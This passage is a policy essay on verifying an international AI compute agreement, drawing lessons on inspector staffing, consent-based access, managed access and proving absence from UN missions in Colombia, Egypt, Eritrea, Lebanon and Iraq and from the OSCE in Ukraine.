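The UN could staff its Colombian mission with military and police officers, whom almost every country has. Far fewer people can judge whether a training record is genuine, and AI companies pay them well. Six evaluators may be too few even for one company. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six would spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

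Continuous inspection, which MIRI's draft requires, takes even more people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one inspector on site at all times takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. Keeping two on site at each of 50 data centres would take about 500 people, more than the total number of international observers in Colombia. Most of them could be guards, electricians and clerks, who are much easier to find than AI researchers.

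Recruiting inspectors early would help. The Security Council authorised preparations for the Colombian mission eight months before the parties signed their peace agreement. Governments could likewise train AI inspectors before they agree on a treaty. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build technical capacity for verification.

### Ties to the inspected companies

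Many of the people best qualified to inspect an AI company have worked for one, own shares in one or hope to join one. Anthropic requires evaluators to have no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But both companies choose who evaluates them, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish.

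Evaluators can still be critical. In May 2026, months before its team moved in, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. One of METR's objections was that a survey Anthropic used as evidence had a small sample. The review suggests that METR is independent, but a company criticized this way could choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

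The Colombian mission also depended on a party it was monitoring. The government was the main supplier of goods and services to the three-way mechanism, and negotiations over how to share costs lasted until the mission's final days. The United Nations says its partnership with the two parties did not compromise the mission's independence, but it planned for the next mission to rely entirely on UN support. An AI body could avoid this dependence by collecting fixed contributions from governments and assigning inspectors itself, so that no company paid or chose its own inspectors.

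### Nationality

The United Nations says its mission in Colombia was more credible because observers came from a range of countries, and especially because Latin American and Caribbean states supported it. A body verifying an AI agreement would find it harder to choose which countries should supply inspectors. Britain, Japan and Singapore all have national AI institutes with relevant expertise, but Britain and Japan are US allies, so China might not regard their inspectors as neutral.

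A team of American, Chinese and international inspectors would copy the best feature of the Colombian mechanism, since each government would hear the findings from its own people. But it would also give a rival's specialists access to the industry's most sensitive sites. A FARC observer who visited an army post learned where some soldiers were that week, whereas a Chinese engineer who saw an American company's training code could remember a method that remained useful for months. Governments have also accused inspectors of spying before. To reduce this risk, the American and Chinese members could count chips and attend interviews, while specialists from countries that both governments had approved examined the code.

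### Knowledge that goes out of date

A military observer's knowledge of rifles and artillery stays useful for much of a career. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year. If that is right, an engineer who left a leading laboratory two years ago, relying on what she knew then, would overestimate the compute needed by a factor of nine. She might dismiss a small cluster as harmless when it was large enough to reach that capability.

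Embedded evaluators can keep up because they see current work every day, but they have trouble passing on what they learn. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, and that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. An international body would need similar limits on what its teams share with each other, so an inspector might know one company's methods well and be years behind on another's. The body could rotate inspectors between companies and a training centre to spread general knowledge, but every company would want a say in what those inspectors were allowed to teach.

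## Access by consent, and what happens when it is withdrawn

Even the best-trained inspector learns very little if she can't enter a site, and whoever controls the site can admit her one month and withdraw that access the next.

### From a mandate to an open gate

A mission needs several kinds of permission. The Security Council, or the General Assembly as in 1956, adopts a mandate that lists the mission's tasks. The parties usually promise access in the ceasefire agreement. The host government then signs a status-of-forces agreement, which sets out what the mission's staff may do in the country and whose laws apply to them.

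The United Nations' *Comprehensive review of the whole question of peace-keeping operations* (1990) contains a model for these agreements. The model lets a mission's people, vehicles, aircraft and equipment move freely throughout the country. The mission must coordinate with the government on large movements through airports or on public roads and railways, and the government supplies maps of minefields. Staff need no visas. The mission can import equipment without duty or other restrictions and set up its own radio and satellite links, but it must agree on the frequencies with the government. Each host can negotiate changes to the model. Kemp says the parties should spell out in detail how monitors may use newer devices such as drones.

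A government that signs these agreements has consented to the mission, but monitors still need someone's cooperation each time they pass a checkpoint, take off in a helicopter or inspect a storage site. The government can therefore make the mission useless by refusing one request after another, without formally withdrawing its consent.

### Egypt, May 1967

The first UN Emergency Force (UNEF), which Hammarskjöld designed, arrived in Egypt in November 1956. Israel refused to admit it, so it patrolled only the Egyptian side of the border. According to UN Peacekeeping, Egypt promised to exercise its rights over the force "in good faith", and the UN promised to keep the force there until its task was complete. They did not settle who would decide when the task was complete. In a memo of August 1957, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957), Hammarskjöld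 accepted that Egypt had the right to withdraw its consent. He thought the only problem was whether that right could and should be limited.

The border stayed quiet for more than ten years. On the evening of 16 May 1967, with tension rising between Israel and Syria, Egypt's military chief of staff demanded that UNEF's commander remove the force's observation posts. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967), Secretary-General U Thant replied that only the Egyptian government could ask the force to leave, and that he would treat a request to stand aside temporarily as a request to leave altogether.

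Egyptian troops occupied a UN post the next day. Egypt's formal request for the force to withdraw reached U Thant at noon on 18 May, and he agreed to it that evening. He argued that the force was in Egypt by agreement, could not work without Egypt's cooperation, and would be in danger if it stayed. He also saw no alternative that would respect Egypt's authority over its territory. India and Yugoslavia had already decided to withdraw their soldiers. U Thant asked Israel to accept the force on its side of the line, and Israel refused.

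Within days Egypt closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. A UN detachment had watched over the strait for ten years, and Israel had said it would treat a closure as a cause for war. War began on 5 June, 20 days after the first demand, and killed 15 UN soldiers, some of them from units waiting to go home. The UN maintains that the withdrawal need not have led to war by itself. The UN is judging its own decision, but its view is plausible because Israel had promised restraint as long as the strait stayed open and attacks across the border did not resume.

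U Thant had good reason to refuse a partial withdrawal, because a UN force stationed behind the Egyptian army could not separate it from the Israeli army. But his refusal left Egypt with no option between expelling the whole force and backing down.

### Eritrea, 2005 to 2008

Eritrea and Ethiopia stopped fighting over their border in 2000. Eritrea agreed to keep its army 25 kilometres back from the Ethiopian positions, so the buffer zone lay on the Eritrean side. Both governments guaranteed the UN mission freedom of movement. But Eritrea and the UN could not agree on a status-of-forces agreement, so the UN's model agreement applied provisionally, according to the United Nations' *Special report of the Secretary-General* (2008).

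The two countries had also promised to accept an independent commission's ruling on their border, which came in 2002. Ethiopia's prime minister called parts of the decision "totally illegal", and the commission never managed to mark the border on the ground. Eritrea's president later complained that the UN mission was helping to maintain an occupation.

Eritrea closed the mission's main supply road to the western sector in March 2004. On 5 October 2005 it banned UN helicopter flights, and then stopped night patrols on its side, as IRIN's *ERITREA-ETHIOPIA* (2005) reported. Without helicopters the mission could not staff 18 of its 40 observation posts in Eritrea, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN vacates nearly half of monitoring posts in Eritrea* (2005). The Security Council threatened sanctions in November, and in December Eritrea expelled the mission's international staff from the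 United States, Canada, Russia and European countries.

In September 2006 Eritrea began limiting the UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE) to half the fuel it needed. The next month Eritrean soldiers moved into the buffer zone with tanks and artillery. Eritrea cut off the fuel completely on 1 December 2007, and in February 2008 the Secretary-General began moving the mission out. On 15 February the Security Council condemned Eritrea's lack of cooperation, according to Security Council Report, and it closed the mission at the end of July. UNMEE's *UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea is withdrawn* attributes the closure to Eritrea's "crippling restrictions" and the loss of fuel.

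Eritrea had made the mission's work impossible without first asking it to leave. It even objected to the relocation, arguing that the peace agreement set out how the mission should end. Each restriction was small enough that the Council could hope to reverse it by negotiation, and by the time the fuel ran out the mission could no longer see most of the zone. Ethiopia was still cooperating but would not accept a long-term mission on its side alone. By then the two armies had exchanged fire several times, but they did not return to full-scale war over the following decade. The two governments made peace in 2018, so the end of monitoring does not always lead to disaster.

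### Lebanon, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the UN Security Council decided to end the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), under pressure from the United States and Israel, although Lebanon wanted it to stay. The force has been in southern Lebanon since 1978. On 28 August the Council voted unanimously to renew its mandate "for a final time", until 31 December 2026, with a year after that to withdraw, according to Khaleej Times' *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission 'for a final time'*. The United States had first wanted the force to close within six months, Euronews' *ООН проголосовала за прекращение деятельности своих миротворческих сил в Ливане* (2025) reports. Israel accused UNIFIL of letting the armed movement Hezbollah grow stronger near the border.

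By late November 2026 UNIFIL had handed none of its positions to the Lebanese army. Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal* reports that Lebanon was looking for another international or European presence, that Israel and the United States opposed a new military force, and that the G7's foreign ministers had failed to agree on a replacement. Israel held a strip reaching about 10 kilometres into Lebanon, according to The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* (2026).

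From 1 January 2027 the remaining peacekeepers may protect UN staff and watch the area around their own posts, but may no longer patrol or monitor the ceasefire generally, as Libnanews' *UNIFIL* explains. The Council's 2006 resolution, which set the terms UNIFIL monitored, remains in force, so Israel and Lebanon will have the same obligations with far fewer people checking compliance.

### Whose permission an AI inspector needs

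In Egypt and Eritrea the UN dealt mainly with one government at a time, whereas at a data centre several parties could each stop an inspection.

| Party | What it controls | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Government of the country where the data centre stands | Visas, police, the site's electricity supply | Fear of spying; no part in the agreement |
| Owner of the data centre | The building, the machines and the records of their use | Cost of interruptions; security |
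| Developer renting the chips | Code, training data and models | Trade secrets |
| Owner's home government | Export licences and laws that bind the owner abroad | Protection of its own industry |

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in the Gulf and rents it to a developer from a third country. Even if the United States and China had agreed to inspections, the inspectors would need a visa from a government that had not. The United States could solve this by letting its companies export AI chips only to countries that admit inspectors. The owner's rental contracts could require every customer to accept inspection, so that nobody would have to negotiate with the developer when inspectors arrived.

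Companies do not sign treaties, so each government would have to pass laws requiring them to admit inspectors. The agreement should also treat a company's refusal as a refusal by the state that has authority over it. Otherwise a government that wanted to hide a training run could ask a friendly company to turn the inspectors away, and avoid being held responsible.

### Sites that governments will want to exclude

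Neither the United States nor China is likely to let foreigners into the data centres of its intelligence agencies or nuclear weapons laboratories. An agreement that simply exempted these data centres would be easy to evade, because the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would fit in one exempt building.

Negotiators could instead cap the total number of chips across all exempt sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would still reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. With 100 chips it would take about 289 days, but an intelligence agency would surely want more than that. A larger exemption might be acceptable if inspectors could count the chips on their way in, confirm that the machines lacked the fast connections that large training runs need, and then measure the site's power use from outside. They would have to return whenever the agency replaced its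 equipment.

### How much notice to require

Egypt gave the UN two days' notice, while the Security Council gave Lebanon 16 months. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state that wants to leave to give three months' notice and explain why. In 90 days the ten thousand chips could complete three successive runs to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a long notice period would help only if inspections continued in full until the last day. UNIFIL's experience suggests that governments should also decide in advance what happens after inspections end, since 16 months was not enough for them to agree on a successor to UNIFIL.

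A government might copy Eritrea and obstruct inspectors without ever giving notice of withdrawal. It could delay visas for inspectors of one nationality, close a road for repairs, or cut the electricity to monitoring devices. The agreement could list such acts and count any that lasts longer than a fixed period as notice of withdrawal. That would apply U Thant's rule but leave time to correct an accidental fault. The period has to be short, because in one day the ten thousand chips would complete about a third of a run to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Inspectors should also bring their own backup power and communications, so that their host can't stop them as easily as Eritrea did by withholding fuel.

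Another weakness was that UNEF operated only on Egypt's side of the border, so Egypt could expel the force without losing any information about Israeli territory. If American and Chinese data centres were both open to inspection, a government that shut the inspectors out would also lose its assurance about what its rival was doing. That loss would not stop a government that expected to gain a decisive lead, but it would discourage casual obstruction.

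### Managed access

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that let the inspected party protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists some of the methods. A factory's managers may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. They may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals covered by the convention. They may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If the inspected state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

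Most of these methods would suit a data centre. Inspectors could choose racks at random and read serial numbers with everything else covered. The trusted clusters described earlier would protect even more. But while covering the computers protects a chemical plant's secrets without weakening the inspection much, in a data centre it could hide the whole violation. Managed access for AI would therefore depend much more on devices that can check a computation without revealing it.

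The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why such limits matter. A state will accept an arms agreement only if it can see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying. But what it sees may also help it attack or outcompete that rival. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

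An inspector who counts chips learns where they are and how the building gets its power, which would help anyone planning to sabotage it. A lower limit on training also requires more transparency, because the operator has to account for more of its chip-hours. Both governments therefore have to reveal more under a strict agreement, and whether they can accept that risk and sign may depend on better devices for managed access.

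### What a refusal tells the inspectors

A data centre that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation or only its owner's trade secrets. Suppose that officials think there is a 10% chance that a site is in violation. They expect 80% of violators to refuse an inspection, along with 30% of compliant sites. These figures are invented to illustrate the method. After a refusal, the probability of a violation is

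(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 23%.

The refusal has more than doubled the officials' suspicion, but the site is still probably compliant. Out of 100 such sites, 35 would have refused, 27 of them run by compliant operators and 8 by violators.

Now suppose that managed access protects trade secrets so well that only 5% of compliant sites still refuse, while violators behave as before. The probability becomes

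0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 ÷ 0.125 = 64%.

The refusal is stronger evidence because honest operators now have less reason to refuse, even though inspectors have learned nothing more about the inside of the building.

But violators would adapt. If the covers and limits made some of them confident enough to let inspectors in, and only 40% of violators refused, the probability that a party refusing access was a violator would be about 47%. Inspectors would have to catch the violators who let them in during the visits.

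The same refusal would also lead different governments to different conclusions. Even with good managed access and violators who refuse 80% of the time, an official who first put the chance of a violation at 2% would raise it to about 25% after a refusal, while one who started at 30% would raise it to about 87%. Because the parties are unlikely to agree on what a refusal means, they should agree in advance on what follows one, such as a second request within a day or a temporary shutdown of the site.

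### Is verification by consent worth anything?

Monitoring by consent can be useful even when a government decides to cheat and throws the monitors out, because the expulsion warns other governments. Egypt, which seems to have done this in 1967, had to expel the UN force in public, 20 days before the war began. Eritrea banned UN flights a year before it sent tanks into the buffer zone. Other governments had time to act on both warnings, so their failure to prevent what followed was not a failure of monitoring.

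Consent also has practical value while it lasts. UNEF spent more than ten years on what had been one of the region's most troubled borders, and the UN recorded relatively few incidents there, most of them minor. The alternative is to compel access, as the Security Council tried to do in Iraq, but either the United States or China could veto such an order against itself.

The sceptic's case is stronger for AI, because a prohibited run can finish before diplomacy can stop it. In the 20 days between Egypt's demand and the war, the ten thousand chips would complete about 70% of a run to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the largest sites might finish one in hours. A warning is useful only if something slows the violator down, such as the removal of parts from idle chips, or if other governments have already prepared a response.

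### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention is designed to limit its members' power to refuse inspections. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state can restrict what inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets, a practice called managed access, but it has no right to turn them away. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

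According to published accounts, no government has ever requested such an inspection. The threat of one may have deterred violations, but the absence of requests doesn't show whether it has. Governments also have reasons not to ask. Requesting a challenge inspection means publicly accusing another state, which can then request one in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the government that asked has embarrassed itself and may have revealed what its spies can see.

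The right also has exceptions. The US law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The timetable is slow by AI standards too. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to give access to the site. In those five days, the ten thousand chips could finish a run to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the operator could erase any records it controlled. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving a chemical plant during the delay, but this would not detect a developer sending a model out over a network.

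An AI agreement should probably keep a right to request challenge inspections for hidden sites, and rely on routine visits and continuous monitoring for the rest. To make that right easier to use, negotiators could give each government a fixed number of short-notice visits a year and expect it to use them all. Khrushchev and the Americans argued over a quota of this kind in 1963, with three and seven visits as the competing numbers. If governments were expected to use their full quota, a visit would no longer be an accusation, and a government could search a suspicious building without explaining its choice.

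## Weapons inspection in Iraq: access under Security Council compulsion

In Iraq after 1991, inspectors had the right to enter any site in the country without notice, because the Security Council had made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. They routinely used this power, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has yet invoked.

### The terms of the 1991 ceasefire

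Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), a formal ceasefire would take effect once Iraq accepted the Council's conditions. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. It also had to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare what it owned and where. Other countries could not buy Iraqi goods, including oil, until the Council agreed that Iraq had met all the disarmament conditions.

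The resolution gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and created a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for all other inspections. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003. Much of the detailed public record comes from UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), in which a UN body judges UN inspections.

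An exchange of letters in May 1991 gave inspectors the right to move freely, copy records, interview staff, take samples and photograph sites from the air. But the system still relied on Iraq to declare its weapons honestly and on inspectors to check the declarations. Iraq's first declarations were incomplete, and it denied having a biological weapons programme. In 1991 it also secretly destroyed many weapons and the related records.

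### What the tools found

The table draws on UNMOVIC's summary and on a later review, UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*.

| Tool | What it achieved | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Gave inspectors the locations of four sites that Iraq later admitted using for biological weapons | Described the sites as legitimate |
| Surprise visits | 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months in 2002–03 | In 1991 Iraq had cleaned its biological sites before the first biological team arrived |
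| Remote cameras | Showed unusual activity and preparations for inspections | Sunlight and dust blocked some lenses; Iraq often avoided using equipment in view |
| Tags on missile parts | Helped to deter prohibited work, in combination with other tools | No separate result on record |
| U-2 flights and satellites | Helped to reveal movements of weapons parts and undeclared destruction | Did not identify the main biological weapons factory |
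| Document searches | Turned up a wall chart of secret projects in 1992 and files on missile suppliers in 2003 | Iraq had removed almost all relevant papers from declared sites |
| Import monitoring | Found no declared import diverted to weapons in 1996–98 | Some purchases through private traders bypassed it |

The United States lent UNSCOM the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, free of charge and in UN colours. UNSCOM had the right to choose where to send the plane, but depended on governments to supply and interpret most of the images it used. The images were most useful for planning inspections.

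Some of the most useful documents looked trivial. One was a wall chart in a construction company director's office that showed every project the company had completed, including nuclear, chemical, biological and missile facilities. Another was the telephone directory of the agency that ran Iraq's military industries, which inspectors found in 1995 and used to work out which organisations reported to which.

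Between 1991 and 1994, inspectors also supervised the destruction of 22,000 filled chemical munitions, more than 16,000 empty ones and 690 tons of chemical agents.

### The factory at Al Hakam

In May 1991 Iraq declared a plant at Al Hakam, saying it would make vaccines or protein from microbes. Inspectors who visited in September noticed air defences around the perimeter and bunker-like buildings, and found the economic case for the products weak. They suspected a weapons plant, but a foreign laboratory found no trace of biological agents in their samples. The plant also lacked the safety equipment that the inspectors thought anyone would need to grow dangerous germs, though Iraq later explained that it had accepted the risk of working without it.

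Foreign governments had sent UNSCOM lists of suspicious sites. Inspectors checked the sites and found that none had been part of the biological programme, and Al Hakam was not on the lists.

Iraq's purchases exposed its biological weapons programme. A government told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Inspectors then drew up a material balance, comparing the amount imported with the amount Iraq could account for. A large unexplained remainder suggests an undeclared use. Under this pressure, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam.

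The rest came out only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan that August. Iraq then revealed a large store of documents at a chicken farm. It admitted filling 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents, and said that it had destroyed them all in 1991. Inspectors had uncovered the production themselves, but it took them four years.

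UN inspectors also failed to recognise evidence they saw. In October 1991 chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realising that Iraq had made them for biological agents. From 1991 to 1995 inspectors visited a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, where Iraq had made botulinum toxin in 1990, and judged it legitimate because nobody had altered its original design.

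The investigation of VX, a nerve agent, followed a similar course. Iraq admitted only to laboratory research in 1991, but in 1996, after UNSCOM had found evidence of much more, it declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). Because no single tool was enough, inspectors had combined purchase records with suppliers' accounts, documents and interviews, and in 1997 they also found traces of the chemicals that VX breaks down into on processing equipment.

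### The breakdown of 1998

Iraq often kept inspectors out despite their legal right to enter. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1060* (1996) called the exclusion of a team from designated sites a clear violation. Iraq replied that some places were too sensitive, and it could support this by citing the mandate, which combined access "anywhere at anytime" with respect for Iraqi sovereignty.

The worst dispute was over Saddam Hussein's palaces. In February 1998 Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special procedures for eight presidential sites, an early form of managed access in which diplomats would accompany the inspectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, the Council endorsed the deal and threatened the "severest consequences" for any violation. But Iraq stopped cooperating that autumn, and the inspectors left in December, shortly before American and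 British aircraft bombed the country. UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002.

Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for its enemies, and had barred American inspectors for a time. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a US research group, says there were reputable reports that inspection data reached foreign intelligence agencies. UNMOVIC's review refers only to a "strong perception" that American influence had compromised UNSCOM.

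UNSCOM could not easily disprove the charge. In 1998 its head office had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them on loan from governments. UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes difficult to show that staff on loan answered only to the commission. Governments also ran the laboratories that tested UNSCOM's samples. UNSCOM did not share the samples with Iraq, which disputed several of the results.

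The leaks gave Iraq good reason to distrust the inspectors, but they do not explain why it was already hiding weapons in 1991. Iraq also doubted that honesty would end the embargo. According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, senior US officials too often gave the impression that the sanctions were aimed at Saddam Hussein's government as well as its weapons. If they were, full disclosure would not have restored Iraq's oil trade.

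UNMOVIC tried to correct these faults. It put nearly all its staff on UN contracts and trained a roster of 350 experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*. It bought commercial satellite images, required at least two laboratories to test each sample taken out of Iraq, and set aside a portion for the Iraqis. Governments could give it intelligence but would get none back. UNMOVIC acknowledges that this rule may have led some governments to share less.

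### Finding nothing in 2003

The new inspectors met much less resistance, with a large American force gathering in the region. Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003) reported in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* that UNMOVIC and the IAEA had made more than 350 inspections in two months with unfettered access. In February UNMOVIC ruled Iraq's Al Samoud-2 missile illegal. Iraq had imported at least 380 engines for it while the inspectors were away. But UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

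UNMOVIC could not say that Iraq had no banned weapons. On 6 March 2003 it completed a 173-page working document, most of it about unresolved questions (UNMOVIC 2003). The next day its chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining tasks would take months, and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The two bodies submitted plans for the remaining work on 19 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq*, and the American-led invasion began within a day.

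The US-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and did not find the stockpiles that the American and British governments had cited as grounds for war. Its findings on biological agents were similar to UNMOVIC's and suggested that Iraq had destroyed its bulk supplies in 1991. Although Iraq had truthfully said it had no biological weapons, it had lied about how it got rid of them. Iraqi scientists told the group that they had destroyed anthrax at an undeclared site near a presidential palace.

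The inspections had worked better than many governments believed. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of the banned programmes. UNMOVIC says that Iraq hid some missile projects in 1992 and 1993, halted them once monitoring was fully running, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002. Sanctions were in force throughout, so inspections may not fully explain these results.

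### Why absence was so hard to prove

Iraq said it had filled about 130,000 chemical munitions, used more than 101,000 of them in combat and had some 28,500 left in January 1991. Inspectors supervised the destruction of about 22,000. Iraq said coalition forces had destroyed 5,500, it had destroyed 500 itself and it could not find another 500. The missing 500 were less than 0.4% of the munitions Iraq said it had filled. However, a 1% error in the number used in combat would amount to more than 1,000 munitions, and nobody could count shells fired in the 1980s.

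As of March 2003, inspectors had also not accounted for 29 (18%) of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq said it had filled and then destroyed. UNMOVIC judged that any agent in those 29 would have decayed by then, even if the bombs were intact. That reasoning would not apply to a missing computer file, because files do not decay.

Like a refused inspection, a failed search means different things to different people. Suppose that a search would find hidden weapons 60% of the time if they existed. An official who thinks there is a 50% chance that they exist should lower that to

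(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

if inspectors find nothing. An official who starts at 90% should still think the chance is 78%. To bring the second official below 5%, the search would have to be more than 99% reliable. These figures are invented, but they help explain why hundreds of inspections did not change the minds of governments that were already nearly certain.

An AI agreement could create the same problem. In the earlier example, a run to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs only 3.2% of the chip-hours that ten thousand chips provide in 90 days. If a disk failure wiped out 4% of an honest operator's records, the remaining records could not rule out a prohibited run. Negotiators should decide in advance how large a gap they will tolerate and what other evidence can fill it. Otherwise a suspicious government can keep asking for more evidence, as Iraq complained that UNSCOM did.

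### Purchases, copies and old samples

Iraq's purchases of growth media are a good argument for tracking AI chips from the factory onwards and comparing sales with the chip register. More than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 foreign bank branches had helped Iraq's weapons programmes, and UNMOVIC points out that Iraq could not conceal the traces its purchases left abroad. Far fewer companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales should be easier to reconstruct.

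But a surplus of chips would be less incriminating than a surplus of growth media, because a company can use ten thousand extra chips legally and profitably. Foreign records also don't cover goods that a country makes itself. China makes some of its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to know how many chips they had produced.

The vaccine plant at Al Dawrah is the closest Iraqi parallel to a data centre. It had a legitimate purpose, Iraq used it for weapons only briefly, and the weapons work required only minor changes to the building. Inspectors with sweeping legal powers visited for four years without discovering that work, because they studied the plant's design but took too few samples of the residue in its equipment. An inspector who checked a data centre's cooling and counted its chips but had no record of past workloads would be making the same mistake.

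Evidence can become more useful as methods of analysis improve. Disinfectant had spoiled some of the inspectors' early samples, but laboratories with better methods later found Iraq's anthrax strain in them. UNMOVIC recommended keeping samples for 15 years. AI inspectors could likewise keep sealed records of what chips had computed, in case researchers find a better way to analyse them. Later analysis would help establish who had broken the agreement, but probably too late to contain the model involved.

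Biological weapons were also hard to account for because, like AI models, they can be copied any number of times from a very small original. Iraq said it had imported 103 vials of bacteria and used 13, and it handed over the other 90 unopened. Inspectors considered it virtually impossible to trace everything grown from the opened vials. Similarly, a government that deleted a prohibited model could not prove that no copy survived. If it also deleted the training records, it would lose its best evidence of what the model had been. An agreement should therefore forbid parties to destroy models, chips or records unless inspectors are present.

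Preventing leaks in AI inspections may be harder than it was in Iraq, because a stolen training method could be worth billions of dollars to a rival company. UNSCOM's experience seems to be an argument against the joint American and Chinese teams suggested earlier, since their members would also owe loyalty to governments. But Iraq had no inspectors on UNSCOM's teams and no right to inspect anyone else. In Colombia, where both parties supplied observers, divided loyalties were easier to accept. Two governments that inspected each other would at least have equal opportunities to spy, and each would risk losing its own access if caught.

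### A defeated state

Iraq accepted inspections because it had lost a war and could not sell its oil. From 1996 it also had to pay for them, with 0.8% of the oil revenue that the UN allowed it to earn. UNMOVIC thinks the inspectors' powers are unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections. None of the Security Council's permanent members opposed Resolution 687; Cuba voted against it, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained (UN Security Council, 1991). But the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have a veto, so either could block a similar resolution.

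Security Council compulsion got inspectors into most sites, but it could not make Iraqi officials tell the truth, and it weakened when the permanent members disagreed. The Washington Institute identifies shaky political support as UNSCOM's weakness. In an AI agreement, the two most important governments would also be the most likely to disagree.

Iraq is a better precedent for inspecting a third country that both the United States and China suspect of hiding a large data centre. Neither would have an obvious reason to use its veto, and together they could cut off most of the country's supply of advanced chips. But even with Security Council backing, inspectors in Iraq took four years to expose a biological weapons programme whose main factory they had visited within six months of the ceasefire.

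## From a recorded violation to a response

In late June 2019, monitors from the OSCE found fresh craters and damaged houses in Pikuzy, a village in eastern Ukraine. In the summary of the OSCE's *Daily report* (2019), they attributed the damage to shelling but did not name the army that fired. Either army could therefore deny responsibility, and nobody had a finding to act on.

### From the crater to the commission

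Once monitors have verified a violation and tried to attribute it, they either publish the finding or give it only to the parties. In many ceasefires, the case then goes to a joint commission made up of both parties and usually a third. If the commission can't settle it, somebody has to decide on a consequence.

The commission can settle many cases itself. For example, its officers might agree that a gunner had misread his map, and his commander might apologise and move the gun. If they disagree about the facts, they can send up a drone or visit the site together. Kemp suggests a "three-in-a-jeep" patrol for this, with monitors and representatives of the parties in one vehicle. He also wants the commission to answer to a parent organisation such as the UN or the OSCE, which could put growing political pressure on a side that commits serious violations.

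A mission can make matters worse by publishing its list of violations before attributing them. Kemp notes that each side can pick out the entries that suit it and blame the other for them, or use them to question the monitors' objectivity.

A joint commission also works only while both sides attend. Ukrainian and Russian officers set up a joint centre in 2014 to help control the ceasefire, but Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017.

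### A thousand violations a day

The OSCE, whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, sent its Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine in March 2014. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) describes it as the world's largest dedicated third-party ceasefire monitoring operation. Its unarmed civilians worked in ten teams, mostly in the two eastern regions, where the line between the armies was about 500 kilometres long.

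The table combines figures from Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020), in *Technological Innovation in the OSCE*, and from The Global Observatory.

| Equipment | What the mission had | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Short- and mid-range drones | About 50, with ranges of 3 to 30 kilometres | Flew low, within reach of gunfire and jamming |
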